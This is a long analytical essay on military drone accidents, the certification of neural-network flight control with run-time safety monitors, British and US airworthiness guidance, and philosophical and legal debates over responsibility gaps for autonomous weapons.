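By the inquiry's figures, the crew could have kept the drone circling for about another seven hours. It had taken off with enough fuel for more than 12 hours, plus a reserve for landing, and had flown for less than five. The forecast gave little hope of better weather that evening, so waiting might only have postponed the problem, but it would have given the crew time to telephone somebody who understood the software. They probably deserve a little of the blame for not waiting. Much more belongs to the people who knew about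 the 2014 accident and left a similar trap in place for a newly qualified pilot.

### The drone that had landed without registering it

The opposite error destroyed WK050 on 13 June 2018, again at West Wales Airport. According to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*, the drone touched down beyond its planned point and its computer failed to register the landing. Near the end of the runway, the computer aborted the landing, powered up the engine and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine when the drone was 12 metres up, and it glided over a road and hit a tree 900 metres past its planned landing point. UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth* adds that it came down less than a mile from a school holding its sports day.

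The official report stated that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident". If the pilot had not intervened, the drone would have completed its go-around and the crew could have tried to land again.

That may be true, but the pilot had only seconds to find it out. The drone had been on the runway and was now climbing towards a road without any order from the crew. It might have been performing a normal go-around or been out of control. Suppose that 95 out of 100 such climbs are normal. A pilot who always cuts the engine will wreck 95 sound drones to stop five faulty ones, and each will come down wherever it happens to glide. Leaving the engine on is then the better policy, but a pilot can follow it only if training has made it familiar or the screen clearly shows that a go-around has begun.

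It is also odd to call the engine cut "the" cause, because neither the missed touchdown nor the pilot's reaction to it would have damaged the drone on its own. Investigators who pick the last event before the crash as the cause will tend to pick a human action, because the crew's job is to step in after the machine has gone wrong.

The three accidents also show that every touchdown test carries some risk. If the test is easy to satisfy, the computer will register gusts and bumps in the air as landings, as it did in 2014 and 2015. A stricter test will miss some gentle or untidy landings, which is usually less dangerous because the drone can fly round and try again. Engineers who choose between these errors are also choosing which emergencies crews will face, so they should tell the crews what to expect.

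Readers outside the ministry can judge the pilot of WK050 more easily than they can judge its software. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the report only after a freedom of information request. It withheld some of what its contractor had supplied, saying that publishing technical details of the contractor's system and processes would harm the contractor's commercial interests. This may be a proper use of the law, but it means that readers can see all of the pilot's action and only part of its context.

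### Wrong readings and error messages

Two other Watchkeepers crashed into the sea off Wales in early 2017, and in both cases the automation was working from bad information or had failed.

WK042 was testing a new ice detection system in bad weather on 3 February. Cambrian News reports that moisture built up in one of its pitot sensors, which measure airspeed. This caused the automated flight system to malfunction, and the drone stalled. Investigators criticised Thales heavily. A crew shown only the airspeed the computer uses has little chance of noticing this kind of error unless the screen also shows that the sensors' readings differ.

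WK043 crashed next, on 24 March, about 20 minutes into a training flight. Army pilots were flying it under instruction from Thales. According to the Morning Star, the engine speed fluctuated almost at once, so they headed out to sea and followed their emergency procedures while a series of error messages appeared. The crew had plenty of warnings but needed a way to tell which ones mattered. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Investigation into Accident Involving a Watchkeeper at Cardigan Bay* (2019) attributed the crash to a computer failure, to which inadequate training had contributed.

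By 2019, the Army had lost five of its 54 Watchkeepers in these accidents.

### The helicopter that flew towards Washington

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that weighs up to 3,150 pounds (about 1,430 kilograms), at Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off, the operators lost their link to it. The Fire Scout was programmed to return to the airfield by itself if this happened, but it flew 23 miles north-north-west instead, into the restricted airspace around Washington.

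The crew's station could no longer command the helicopter and presumably no longer received its readings. FlightGlobal reports that the operators regained control by switching to another ground station. According to IEEE Spectrum, this took about half an hour, and fighters were nearly sent to intercept the helicopter. The Navy told the Federal Aviation Administration that the intruder was one of its own aircraft.

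Afterwards, the Navy blamed a "software anomaly" and restricted Fire Scout flights. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that the software error combined with "an unfortunate user action".

The operators were in much the same position as the sleeping captain whose watch officer ignored clear orders, except that the Fire Scout had no officer aboard to blame. The Navy could restrict the aircraft and correct the software, but any blame for the missed return had to fall on the people who wrote and tested the program, unless the operators should have known to avoid the "user action". The Predator crew whose display selections froze the controls probably could not have known to avoid those selections.

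### Whether operators take the blame for machines

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that operators often do take the blame in such cases. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish suggests that the operator of an automated system can instead protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for an accident. This happens because control is spread over many people and machines, while the public, the press and the courts still look for one person who was in charge. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the loss of Air France Flight 447 and a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

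The military accidents offer only limited support for her argument. Investigators named flawed software as a causal factor in the loss of WK006, criticised the contractor over WK042, and blamed a computer failure and poor training for the loss of WK043. The Navy said publicly that software had sent the Fire Scout the wrong way. The inquiry into WK031 linked the accident to the crew's overrides but also noted the system's mistake. Only the report on WK050 attributed the accident squarely to the operator.

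One reason may be that the investigators had instructions to look beyond the crew. Under its terms of reference, the WK006 panel had to examine orders and policies, the state of the equipment, the crew's training, the planning of the flight and how officers supervised it. It also had to consider whether the accident resembled the previous one. A panel with those instructions will probably find faults in several places. The purpose was to prevent a recurrence, and blaming the pilot does very little to prevent one if the next pilot will use the same software.

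These cases are not a very hard test of Elish's claim, however, because nobody died in any of them. When a machine has killed people, families want somebody to answer for it, manufacturers have more to lose and prosecutors may take an interest. Military investigators may also find it easier to criticise a contractor than their own service. And finding a cause is different from assigning blame, so a pilot who comes out of an inquiry well could still be passed over for promotion because of the accident.

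Elish's idea fits WK050 well, since the pilot had little control over the situation and the report named the pilot's action as the cause, but even there it can be taken too far. Operators of automated systems do sometimes make bad mistakes, and a pilot who had practised automatic go-arounds many times and cut the engine anyway would deserve a good share of the blame. An inquiry's finding against the operator should not carry much weight unless it establishes what the pilot could see, what training had covered and how much time there was.

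### How well people watch machines

A well-known experiment suggests that people are bad at monitoring unreliable machines in exactly the conditions that drone crews work in, even though having a person watch the machine is the usual safeguard.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied how people monitor automation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Forty volunteers each spent four half-hour sessions at a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges for faults, and they had to catch any fault the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

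People with the steady system caught only about a third of the faults it missed, while those with the changeable system caught about four-fifths. When watching the gauges was their only task, people did it very well with either system. It seems that people can supervise a machine but stop checking one that behaves consistently when they have other things to do.

The experiment is old, and a desktop simulator is very different from a military control station. Professional crews also have more training and more at stake than the volunteers did. However, even the more reliable version of the system missed roughly one fault in eight, which regularly reminded the volunteers to stay alert. A flight computer may perform hundreds of landings between failures, so a crew would have much less reason to expect one.

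An officer who tells a pilot to watch an automatic landing has delegated a task and should make sure that the pilot can do it. The officer should ask what the pilot will see when the computer is wrong, how long the pilot will have to react, and what else the pilot will be doing at the time. If Watchkeeper's touchdown test gave a wrong result, the pilot had about a second to react. Training and diligence could not have made that supervision work, so the protection had to come from better software, an independent sensor or a rule against landing in fog.

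A more recent British accident led to similar changes. *Experimental Drone Variant 4J, UAS registration N-A* describes a civil test flight over Salisbury Plain on 11 December 2025, in which a faulty navigation module took a drone outside its permitted area. The flight was ended deliberately once the drone was confirmed to be over safe ground. The operator has since changed the software so that the drone can switch to other sources of navigation, which leaves fewer problems for the remote pilot to catch. It has also added a clear alert to help the pilot notice when the position data look wrong.

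## Approving software that learns

After Watchkeeper WK006 crashed, investigators could find the flaw in its landing software because engineers had written the rules that the computer followed. A neural network is a program that relies on thousands or millions of numbers instead of such rules. A training process changes these numbers little by little until the program does well on examples or in simulated practice. Somebody must still sign that an aircraft flown by a neural network is fit to fly.

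### What the signature rests on

An official who approves ordinary flight software has a trail of requirements, a set of test results and a safety case. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) describes the trail as running from what the whole system must do, through what the software must do and how it will do it, to the code and the checks on it. Engineers should be able to trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and each piece of code back to the reason for it.

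For a landing computer, one requirement might be to lower the nose only after touchdown, and the next level of detail might be a test like Watchkeeper's one-metre threshold. An engineer reading that test can ask where the height reading comes from and what happens if it is wrong.

A trained network breaks this trail because nobody writes down how it meets the requirements engineers set for it. A network trained on recordings of thousands of landings might recognise touchdowns better than Watchkeeper's software did, but nobody could point to the part of it that represents "below one metre".

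Tests also become less informative. Testers of ordinary software read the design to decide what to test. If a rule changes at a height of one metre, they test just above and below that height. A neural network's output may change abruptly where nobody would think to test, such as at one combination of speed, crosswind and engine vibration.

Testers can instead run the network many times. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 landings, they need about 30,000 landings in a row without a failure, in conditions like those it will meet in service. Only a simulator can provide that many, so the result depends on how realistic the simulator is.

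To replace the missing step, the Ministry of Defence requires project teams to show that the training method and the data together meet the intent of the requirement. The data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and a separate team should check the network on data kept apart from the training set. Balanced data may include rare cases more often than they occur in practice. If one landing in 500 takes place in fog, data in the same proportion will give the network very few examples of fog to learn from. The official who signs therefore relies partly on recordings he or she has probably never looked at.

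### What the regulators advise

Britain's current position is in notice MAA/RN/2025/04, the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025). It is guidance, not a rule. The Authority treats AI like any other way of developing a system, so engineers must assure the result to the same level that its use would otherwise require. For early uses of machine learning in aircraft, it recommends that they:

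- choose suitable training methods, such as learning from large, good-quality sets of labelled examples
- keep the model fixed after training
- use it only within a defined "operational design domain", meaning the conditions its designers intended it for

The Authority also suggests surrounding the model with conventional safety monitors that limit what the whole aircraft can do. It expects "significant certification challenges" from systems that perform safety functions and adapt in use. On a drone without a certified design, such a system would probably leave a gap in the evidence, and the operator might need a manual override, a kill switch or restrictions on where the drone flies.

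The Authority considers that testing cannot fill the gap, because nobody can test complex software of any kind in every foreseeable condition. Applicants should therefore assume that the AI will sometimes misbehave and plan for it.

Where AI replaces existing software or a person, engineers may be able to argue that it performs at least as well overall. This is a reasonable standard, but an average can hide conditions in which the AI does worse. Suppose pilots crash ten times in 100,000 landings, in all sorts of weather, and a network crashes eight times in as many landings, always in fog. The network is safer overall, but a unit based on a foggy coast should keep its pilots.

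The earlier British notice, the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), gave engineers much less guidance. The Authority asked for fail-safe modes and rigorous trials, and promised aviation standards for AI "in due course". It did not recommend fixed models or monitors. By 2025 it no longer promised its own standards and referred applicants to guidance from European regulators, the University of York and industry groups, one of which was still drafting its standard.

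The Authority also dropped its description of AI as "inherently non-deterministic". That was probably wise, because a fixed network normally gives the same answer to exactly the same input. The difficulty is predicting its answer to an untried input. Prince, in *The AI Test Force*, quotes Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, as saying that a learning algorithm can do the same task twice with completely different results. That can happen if the program uses random numbers, or if two situations that look identical to a person differ slightly in the sensor readings.

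American advice is older and more general. The US Air Force advisory *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), which the service's technical airworthiness authority signed, warns that learning software typically does not meet all the usual expectations for safety-critical software. Programme offices may need special architectures and a tailored set of airworthiness criteria, and should consult the service's experts early. The Air Force does not seem to have published a successor.

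The British notice is more useful to an engineer because it names features to build. Neither document specifies how much evidence an official should require. Outside standards do not settle this either. *Enhancing Safety in Military Aviation* (Delgado-Aguilera Jurado, Ortolá Plaza and colleagues, 2025) found that existing standards mainly cover less critical and less autonomous systems that learn from labelled examples. Those systems differ greatly from a network that learns to dogfight by trial and error in a simulator.

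### A checked monitor around an unchecked controller

With run-time monitoring, an official can approve an aircraft without knowing why its network does what it does. It works roughly as follows:

1. The network, which nobody has fully checked, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts where that command would take the aircraft. The monitor is a conventional program, simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.
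3. The monitor then works out whether a simple fallback manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and climbing, could still keep the aircraft safe from there.
4. If it could, the aircraft carries out the command. If not, the fallback takes over.
5. The cycle repeats many times a second.

Suppose a drone must stay above 500 metres, and its network puts it into a dive at 50 metres a second. The fallback can pull the drone up at 20 metres per second squared, so it needs 62.5 metres (50² ÷ 40) to stop the descent. The controls take a second to respond, during which the drone falls another 50 metres. The monitor must therefore step in at 612.5 metres. If its designers forgot the delay, it will wait until 562.5 metres, and the drone will drop 50 metres below the limit even though the monitor worked as designed.

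So the monitor needs an accurate model of the aircraft and accurate readings. A blocked airspeed sensor like the one on Watchkeeper WK042 could mislead the network and the monitor in the same way. Giving the monitor its own sensors would reduce this risk.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applies this kind of prediction to avoiding other aircraft and forbidden areas. Its method can formally guarantee safety if its mathematical assumptions hold. The researchers tried it around a neural network, but only in simulation.

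A related system, Guardrails, has flown on a real jet. As the aircraft nears a limit, it gradually blends the fallback's commands with the original ones instead of switching suddenly to the fallback. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), it passed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. However, the original commands came from a human pilot, not a network. Fourteen successes out of fourteen are compatible with a failure rate of almost one in five, so most of the confidence has to come from the mathematics.

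### How the X-62A got into the air

Guardrails flew on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to imitate other aircraft. In late 2022, the school and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let machine-learning software fly it. Until then, high risk and a "lack of independent control" had kept such software out of flight-critical systems, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

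The X-62A already had independent control. Calspan's *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight* explains that the jet's original flight control computer keeps running beside the experimental system. Either the safety pilot or the aircraft can disconnect the experimental system. The automatic disconnections, called "safety trips", date from the 1990s and cover more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that things "still look like they're going bad initially" after a trip, and then slowly improve.

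The school did not change the trips when it added machine learning, so it could change more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights without treating each version as a new aircraft. Chris Cotting, the school's director of research, told Breaking Defense (2023) that he could change the software at the aircraft, use the aircraft as its own ground simulator, and fly twice a day. Gray said every test was rated "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16.

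In effect, the school relied on the trips and the pilots rather than on the network, and it also controlled the conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a proposed formation flight of this kind, assumed that engineers would plan every scenario and test it in simulation, and that a human would fly the aircraft into and out of the test range.

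In 2023, the X-62A fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour, and the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI. If that was the combined speed of two jets flying at each other, they were little more than a second apart. A pilot could not have corrected a sudden wrong turn at that point, so safety must have depended heavily on the rules for setting up and breaking off each encounter.

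The school has since tried harder tasks. DefenseScoop reported that in 2026 the jet made 27 autonomous interceptions in eight flights, and that in one programme the software used live data from an infrared sensor. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reported that safety pilots were still aboard that year. The X-62A is therefore good evidence that a test team can fly immature software safely, but much weaker evidence that the software would be safe by itself.

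### Without a pilot aboard

A drone can have the same kind of network and monitor as the X-62A, but its fallback has to do more.

| Part | X-62A | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Proposes commands | Proposes commands |
| Monitor | Over 200 limits on the aircraft | Similar limits, and probably a map of what is below |
| First fallback | Steadies the aircraft | Steadies the aircraft |
| What happens next | The safety pilot flies home | The drone circles, goes home or ends the flight, unless a remote pilot takes over |

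On the X-62A, the automatic fallback only has to work for a few seconds. On a drone it may have to finish the flight, and even an apparently simple instruction to return home can fail, as it did on the Fire Scout that flew towards Washington. A remote pilot can help if the link works, but has less information than a pilot in the cockpit and usually responds after a short delay. A kill switch that relies on the same link won't work if the link is lost.

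A drone's advantage is that it is expendable, so over an empty range the fallback could simply stop the engine. An operator with a poorly understood neural network may therefore do better to move the flight to such a range than to spend a year on more tests.

### Senior AI officers and duty holders

JSP 936 also requires each large defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure the organisation has suitable processes for developing and using AI. By October 2025, 17 organisations had one, including the Royal Air Force and the Oil and Pipeline Agency, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These officers send in yearly statements, backed by evidence, on whether their organisations follow the ministry's ethical principles for AI.

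Each use of AI also needs a risk rating, which determines who must approve it. The highest risks go to one of the ministry's two most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. A defence-wide committee might consider the next level, and the organisation itself can approve moderate and minor risks. The rating assumes that all precautions are in place "and working as intended". A good monitor can therefore lower the rating and move the decision to somebody more junior. That person ought to ask what the rating would be if the monitor failed.

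The new posts partly duplicate the duty holder's role. When AI moves from development into operational use, the receiving organisation's senior AI officer must "understand and accept the risk of using the product". The duty holder must also accept the risk to life from the aircraft that uses it. If the network causes a crash, each could say that the other had accepted the relevant risk.

The ministry's 2025 report reduces the overlap by describing the senior AI officer's role as strategic and excluding from it certifying systems, assuring individual systems and deploying them. On that reading, the senior AI officer answers for whether the RAF has a sound way to examine learning software, while the duty holder answers for flying a particular drone that contains it. This division is sensible but fits awkwardly with the directive's wording about accepting risk. The directive leaves further detail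 to a second part, which was not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a military ethics project.

The directive does help duty holders who doubt an AI system's training data, because they should know whom to ask. The ministry says that an AI system's behaviour is "not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder", and it wants named people to answer for contributing factors such as the correctness of the training data. The ministry also accepts that some uses of AI are too hard to assure, and forbids them. In 2025 it said its arrangements were at a "formative stage", and the senior AI officers reported that they needed more experts.

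### Behaviour inside the limits

A monitor lets a duty holder sign for a drone that will stay above a certain height, inside a certain area and below a certain speed, but it gives her no assurance about what the drone will do within those limits.

Suppose a network has learned to keep vehicles in view of a drone's camera. Two similar trucks drive along parallel roads, and the network reverses the drone's turn every two seconds to watch both. No single turn breaks a limit. After an hour and 1,800 reversals, the motor that moves a control surface overheats and fails, and the drone falls on a car. Nobody had limited the number of reversals, because no human pilot would fly like that.

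The duty holder must explain why she accepted the drone with those limits. If the simulator recorded rapid reversals and nobody read the records, much of the blame belongs to the test engineers, and some to the type airworthiness authority if he or she never asked what the records contained. If thorough testing never produced the behaviour, perhaps nobody deserves much blame, though the duty holder still has to account for the accident.

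The British regulator's approach is to include the uncertainty in the safety case and keep looking for evidence against that case once the drone is in service. The Ministry of Defence adds that people can measure a network's overall performance and judge whether the risk is worth taking, even if nobody can explain its individual decisions. A duty holder can reasonably formally accept a low accident rate on this basis, as she already does with engines whose individual failures nobody can predict.

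The comparison with engines has limits. Engines of one type mostly fail in ways engineers have seen before, and inspectors can find a cracked blade. Monitoring in service may reveal a network's odd behavior only after it has hurt someone. The designers can then add a limit on reversals, but they cannot show that the network has no other odd behavior of the same kind.

### A model retrained overnight

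Both regulators would find it easier if networks never changed, but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a model that tested well can fail six months later because its surroundings have changed or an enemy has adapted. Hegseth's July 2025 memorandum on small drones called for nightly retraining in response to the same problem. Some software goes further and adjusts itself during flight. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* claims this for a control system the company tried on the X-62A.

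The Ministry of Defence treats a retrained model as a changed one that needs new evidence. Testers must check the old behaviours as well as the new, because training can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses one skill while gaining another. Before anyone reuses the model, the person who owns the risk must know enough about the model's weaknesses to understand that risk. A duty holder can meet these requirements when updates come every six months, but is unlikely to manage it when they come daily.

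The duty holder could instead approve the process for updating the model. The monitor and the flight limits would stay fixed, automated tests would run after each night's training, and a named engineer would release the new model or keep the old one. Under this ordinary form of delegation, the engineer would answer for each release, and the duty holder would answer for the tests, the limits and the choice of engineer. Neither the British regulator nor the US Air Force appears to have published rules for such an arrangement.

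A nightly test would not catch every fault. Suppose one retraining in 50 introduces a fault that causes a failure once in 500 flights, and the test consists of 1,000 simulated flights. The test will miss the fault about 13.5 per cent of the time (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). Over a year of nightly retraining, about seven models will have the fault, and one of them will probably pass. If the team responds to each failed test by retraining and trying again, more faulty models will pass by luck.

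The duty holder can reduce that number by asking for longer tests or less frequent training, and can make a missed fault less harmful by keeping the drone away from towns. However, CSIS found that the ministry had not yet turned its requirements for monitoring and renewed assurance into specific contract terms. Without such terms, she may have to ask the supplier for test results it never agreed to provide.

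## Whether autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible

When a trained network behaves in a way that no test revealed, the duty holder, the engineers and the pilot may all have done their jobs properly. The failure might wreck a surveillance drone, but if the network controls a weapon, it might wrongly kill people without anyone deserving blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and some think it is enough reason not to use autonomous weapons.

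### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), a paper about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. The maker of an ordinary machine knows the rules it follows, so people can fairly blame the maker for bad rules and the operator for ignoring the instructions. A learning machine's behaviour also depends on the surroundings it learns from, which leaves the maker and operator with less control. Matthias concluded that neither could predict its behaviour, even in principle. He argued that society would have to do without such machines or accept that nobody deserved blame for some of the harm they did.

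Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombing a column of enemy soldiers who had clearly shown that they wanted to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. Put together, the two philosophers' argument is:

1. People deserve blame for a wrong only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
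2. No person has enough control over what an autonomous weapon attacks, or enough foresight of it.
3. The weapon itself cannot deserve blame.

C: Therefore, when an autonomous weapon wrongly kills someone, nobody deserves blame.

Sparrow considers three parties who might be to blame. The programmers may have warned the armed forces that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case whoever used it anyway took the risk. The more the weapon decides for itself, the less its decisions can be attributed to the programmers. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

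Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame the commander for the weapon's choice of target if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then don't determine what it attacks. The commander looks like a better candidate because commanders already take the blame for shells that land in the wrong place, but shells don't choose where to land.

Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be held responsible either, because blaming something makes sense only if it can be punished, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them fully but are too young to deserve full blame.

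He also thinks that an army can fight justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, because it owes its enemies at least that. If he is right, armies should not use these weapons even where they would make fewer mistakes than people.

### What a commander controls

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the claim that commanders lack control and argues that being in command can itself make a superior morally responsible. The comparison with ordinary soldiers supports him. An officer cannot be sure what a frightened young soldier will do, but decides whether to send him, where, and with what orders. The commander of an autonomous weapon makes much the same decisions, and may have tighter control in some ways, since a drone's fuel limits how long it can fly.

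However, if a well-trained soldier shoots a prisoner against orders, the soldier is to blame even if the commander is innocent. If a well-tested machine does the same and its commander is innocent, there may be nobody to blame. Himmelreich's argument shows that commanders can deserve blame for what an autonomous weapon does, but not that a commander always will.

Matthias sets too strict a standard of foresight for responsibility. A farmer who keeps a bad-tempered bull in a field with a public footpath can't predict whom it will charge, but deserves blame if it injures a walker. The farmer only had to foresee the kind of thing that might happen.

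Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 2,000 missions, and an air force plans 4,000 missions a year. Nobody can say which missions will go wrong, but the official who approves the plan should expect about two wrongful attacks a year. That is enough foresight to require the official to justify the plan. If the justification is good, though, the official deserves no blame for the two attacks, so showing that somebody had foresight doesn't by itself remove the responsibility gap.

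### Sharing the blame

In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke rejects Sparrow's search for one person to carry all the blame, arguing that armed forces have never worked that way. Each level of a military hierarchy limits what the level below may do and shares responsibility for the result. If an autonomous weapon operates inside the same hierarchy, its makers and the military and civilian leaders above it can share the blame for what it does.

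This fits the accidents involving the British Army's Watchkeeper drones, to which designers, trainers and crews all contributed. It also explains why Sparrow can make each candidate look innocent, since he asks whether each one controlled the whole outcome, which nobody did.

But people can share blame only if some of them did something wrong. If a programmer, a tester, a minister and a commander each made a reasonable decision, and those decisions together killed a family, there is no blame to divide among them. Schulzke's reply works best when someone in the hierarchy has been careless, which is probably true of most disasters but not all.

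Sharing responsibility also becomes harder when a weapon's parts belong to different units. On 4 September 2026, a UN expert group adopted a description of lethal autonomous weapons that covers any set of weapons and other technology which, "operating together", can find, choose and attack a target without an operator's intervention. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds the target, another confirms it and a third device attacks. The devices that do each job may change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance which of them make up the weapon.

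If the sensor belongs to the navy, the software to an intelligence agency and the missile to the army, three commanders each control one part of the attack, and each can reasonably assume that another is checking the target. Somebody has to put one of them in charge of the whole attack before it starts.

### A machine that decides but deserves no blame

Michael Robillard thinks the argument that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible rests on a confusion. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), he calls it incoherent to say that a weapon makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. If the weapon is a real agent, it deserves the blame itself. Otherwise it is more like an institution in physical form, and its "decisions" come from the people who set it up. Working out who is to blame is then the same kind of problem as it is for any harm that many people cause together.

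Robillard is probably right that today's weapons are more like institutions than agents. But it seems possible for something to choose without deserving blame. A guard dog chooses whom to bite, and nobody thinks it deserves blame in the way a burglar does. Sparrow's child soldiers are a more troubling example. Robillard could reply that a dog does not make genuine decisions, but that would not solve the practical problem, because an investigator would still have to find out whether the owner had done anything wrong.

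### Whether a gap would matter

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody may deserve blame for some deaths caused by autonomous weapons, but deny that this makes the weapons wrong. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), they argue that the weapons should be judged by how fairly they distribute the risks of war, and that governments have a duty to regulate their design and manufacture accordingly. Similarly, a bridge built to a sensible engineering standard may still collapse in a freak storm without anybody having done wrong.

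Suppose crewed aircraft would wrongly kill ten civilians in a campaign, and autonomous ones would kill four. A rule that allowed only crewed aircraft would give the public more people to blame, but six more civilians would die. Most civilians in the area would presumably prefer the autonomous aircraft. If the autonomous aircraft instead saved ten pilots but killed six more civilians than crewed ones would, the distribution of risk would seem much less fair, since only the pilots agreed to go to war.

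In *Robots, Law, and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher warned that when robots do harm, people will want to punish someone and find no suitable target, which could lead them to punish the wrong person. Elish has a similar worry about operators who absorb the blame for machines. But Danaher later suggested, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that some responsibility gaps may be welcome, because certain choices are terrible for whoever has to make them.

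The comparison with bridges is persuasive for rare accidents with well-tested machines. But bridge builders have strong reasons to find faults before the bridge opens. A responsibility gap matters most when the people who benefit from it can make it bigger. If officers could avoid blame by not knowing how a weapon behaves, they would have a reason to test it less, and the gap would grow.

### A careless commander and a careful one

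Suppose two commanders each send out the same type of drone, which searches an area for enemy radar vehicles and attacks them without further human approval.

The first commander's staff tell her that engineers have tested the drone only over desert. She wants to use it over farmland and has a week to request more tests, but does not. She gives the drone an area 20 kilometres square to search for eight hours, with no limit on the number of attacks. The drone mistakes a combine harvester for a radar vehicle and kills the driver.

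There is no gap in responsibility in this case. The commander could not have predicted what happened with the harvester, but she knew that nobody knew how the drone would behave over farms, and she chose where and when to use it and within what limits. She bears much of the blame. Whoever gave her a weapon in that condition bears some too, and would bear more if they had hidden the test results from her.

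Engineers have tested the second commander's drone over farmland in every season, and the tests included surrendering crews. He limits the drone to an area five kilometres square, a sixteenth the size of the first commander's, and allows it one hour and one attack. His staff check for civilians, and an operator stands ready to recall it. The drone finds a radar vehicle whose crew are standing beside it under a white flag, and attacks before the operator can react.

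A human pilot who saw the flag and fired would deserve severe blame. This commander does not seem to deserve any, and neither do the engineers if they were equally careful. This is a real responsibility gap, but it is narrower than Sparrow's argument suggests, because it arises only when a person in the machine's place would have deserved blame for the same act. If the drone had attacked a farmer's weather radar that any pilot would also have mistaken for a military one, the case would be more like the Kabul strike, an honest mistake that people can make without an autonomous weapon.

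The military rule about delegation does not close this gap, because it mainly concerns duty and accountability, and the gap concerns blame. The second commander must still explain why he launched the drone, report what happened and keep similar drones on the ground until engineers understand the failure. An inquiry could at least question him, even if the families of the dead had nobody to punish.

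Even that depends on what the commander could find out and whether he could refuse to use the drone. If the manufacturer had kept the test results secret, or a superior had ordered him to use the drone within the hour, he could explain very little. The rule would then only identify someone to hold responsible, and the inquiry should question the superior and the manufacturer instead.

### Command responsibility in criminal law

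Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty because of subordinates' crimes. The two treaties that state it most clearly are Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) and the Rome Statute (1998), which set up the International Criminal Court. Britain, Canada and Australia are parties to both, while the United States has joined neither, though American military law also recognises the doctrine.

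Under Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, states must require commanders to prevent breaches of the law by people under their control, and to suppress and report them where necessary. Commanders must also make sure that their troops know the law, and start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate.

Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not excuse superiors who knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that the subordinate was committing it or was going to. They are liable if they did not take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it.

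Article 28 of the Rome Statute is more detailed, and each element it requires a prosecutor to prove against a military commander poses some difficulty if a machine did the killing.

| What the prosecutor must prove | Difficulty with a machine |
|---|---|
| Forces committed a crime that the court can try | The court tries only people, and most of its crimes require intent |
| The commander had effective command and control of those forces | A commander may control a drone very well, but "forces" ordinarily means people |
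| The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit crimes | Knowing that a drone sometimes fails is not the same as knowing that a crime is coming |
| The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for prosecution | A commander can ground a drone but cannot have it prosecuted |
| The crimes resulted from a failure to control the forces properly | The cause may lie in training data from years earlier |

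The hardest obstacle to holding a commander responsible is the lack of a crime. A drone that attacks surrendering soldiers has no intention to break the law, so it commits no crime for which its commander could share the guilt. Article 86 refers to a "breach" instead of a crime, but the breach must still be "committed by a subordinate". Although a court could stretch that phrase to cover a machine, the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve doubts in favour of the accused.

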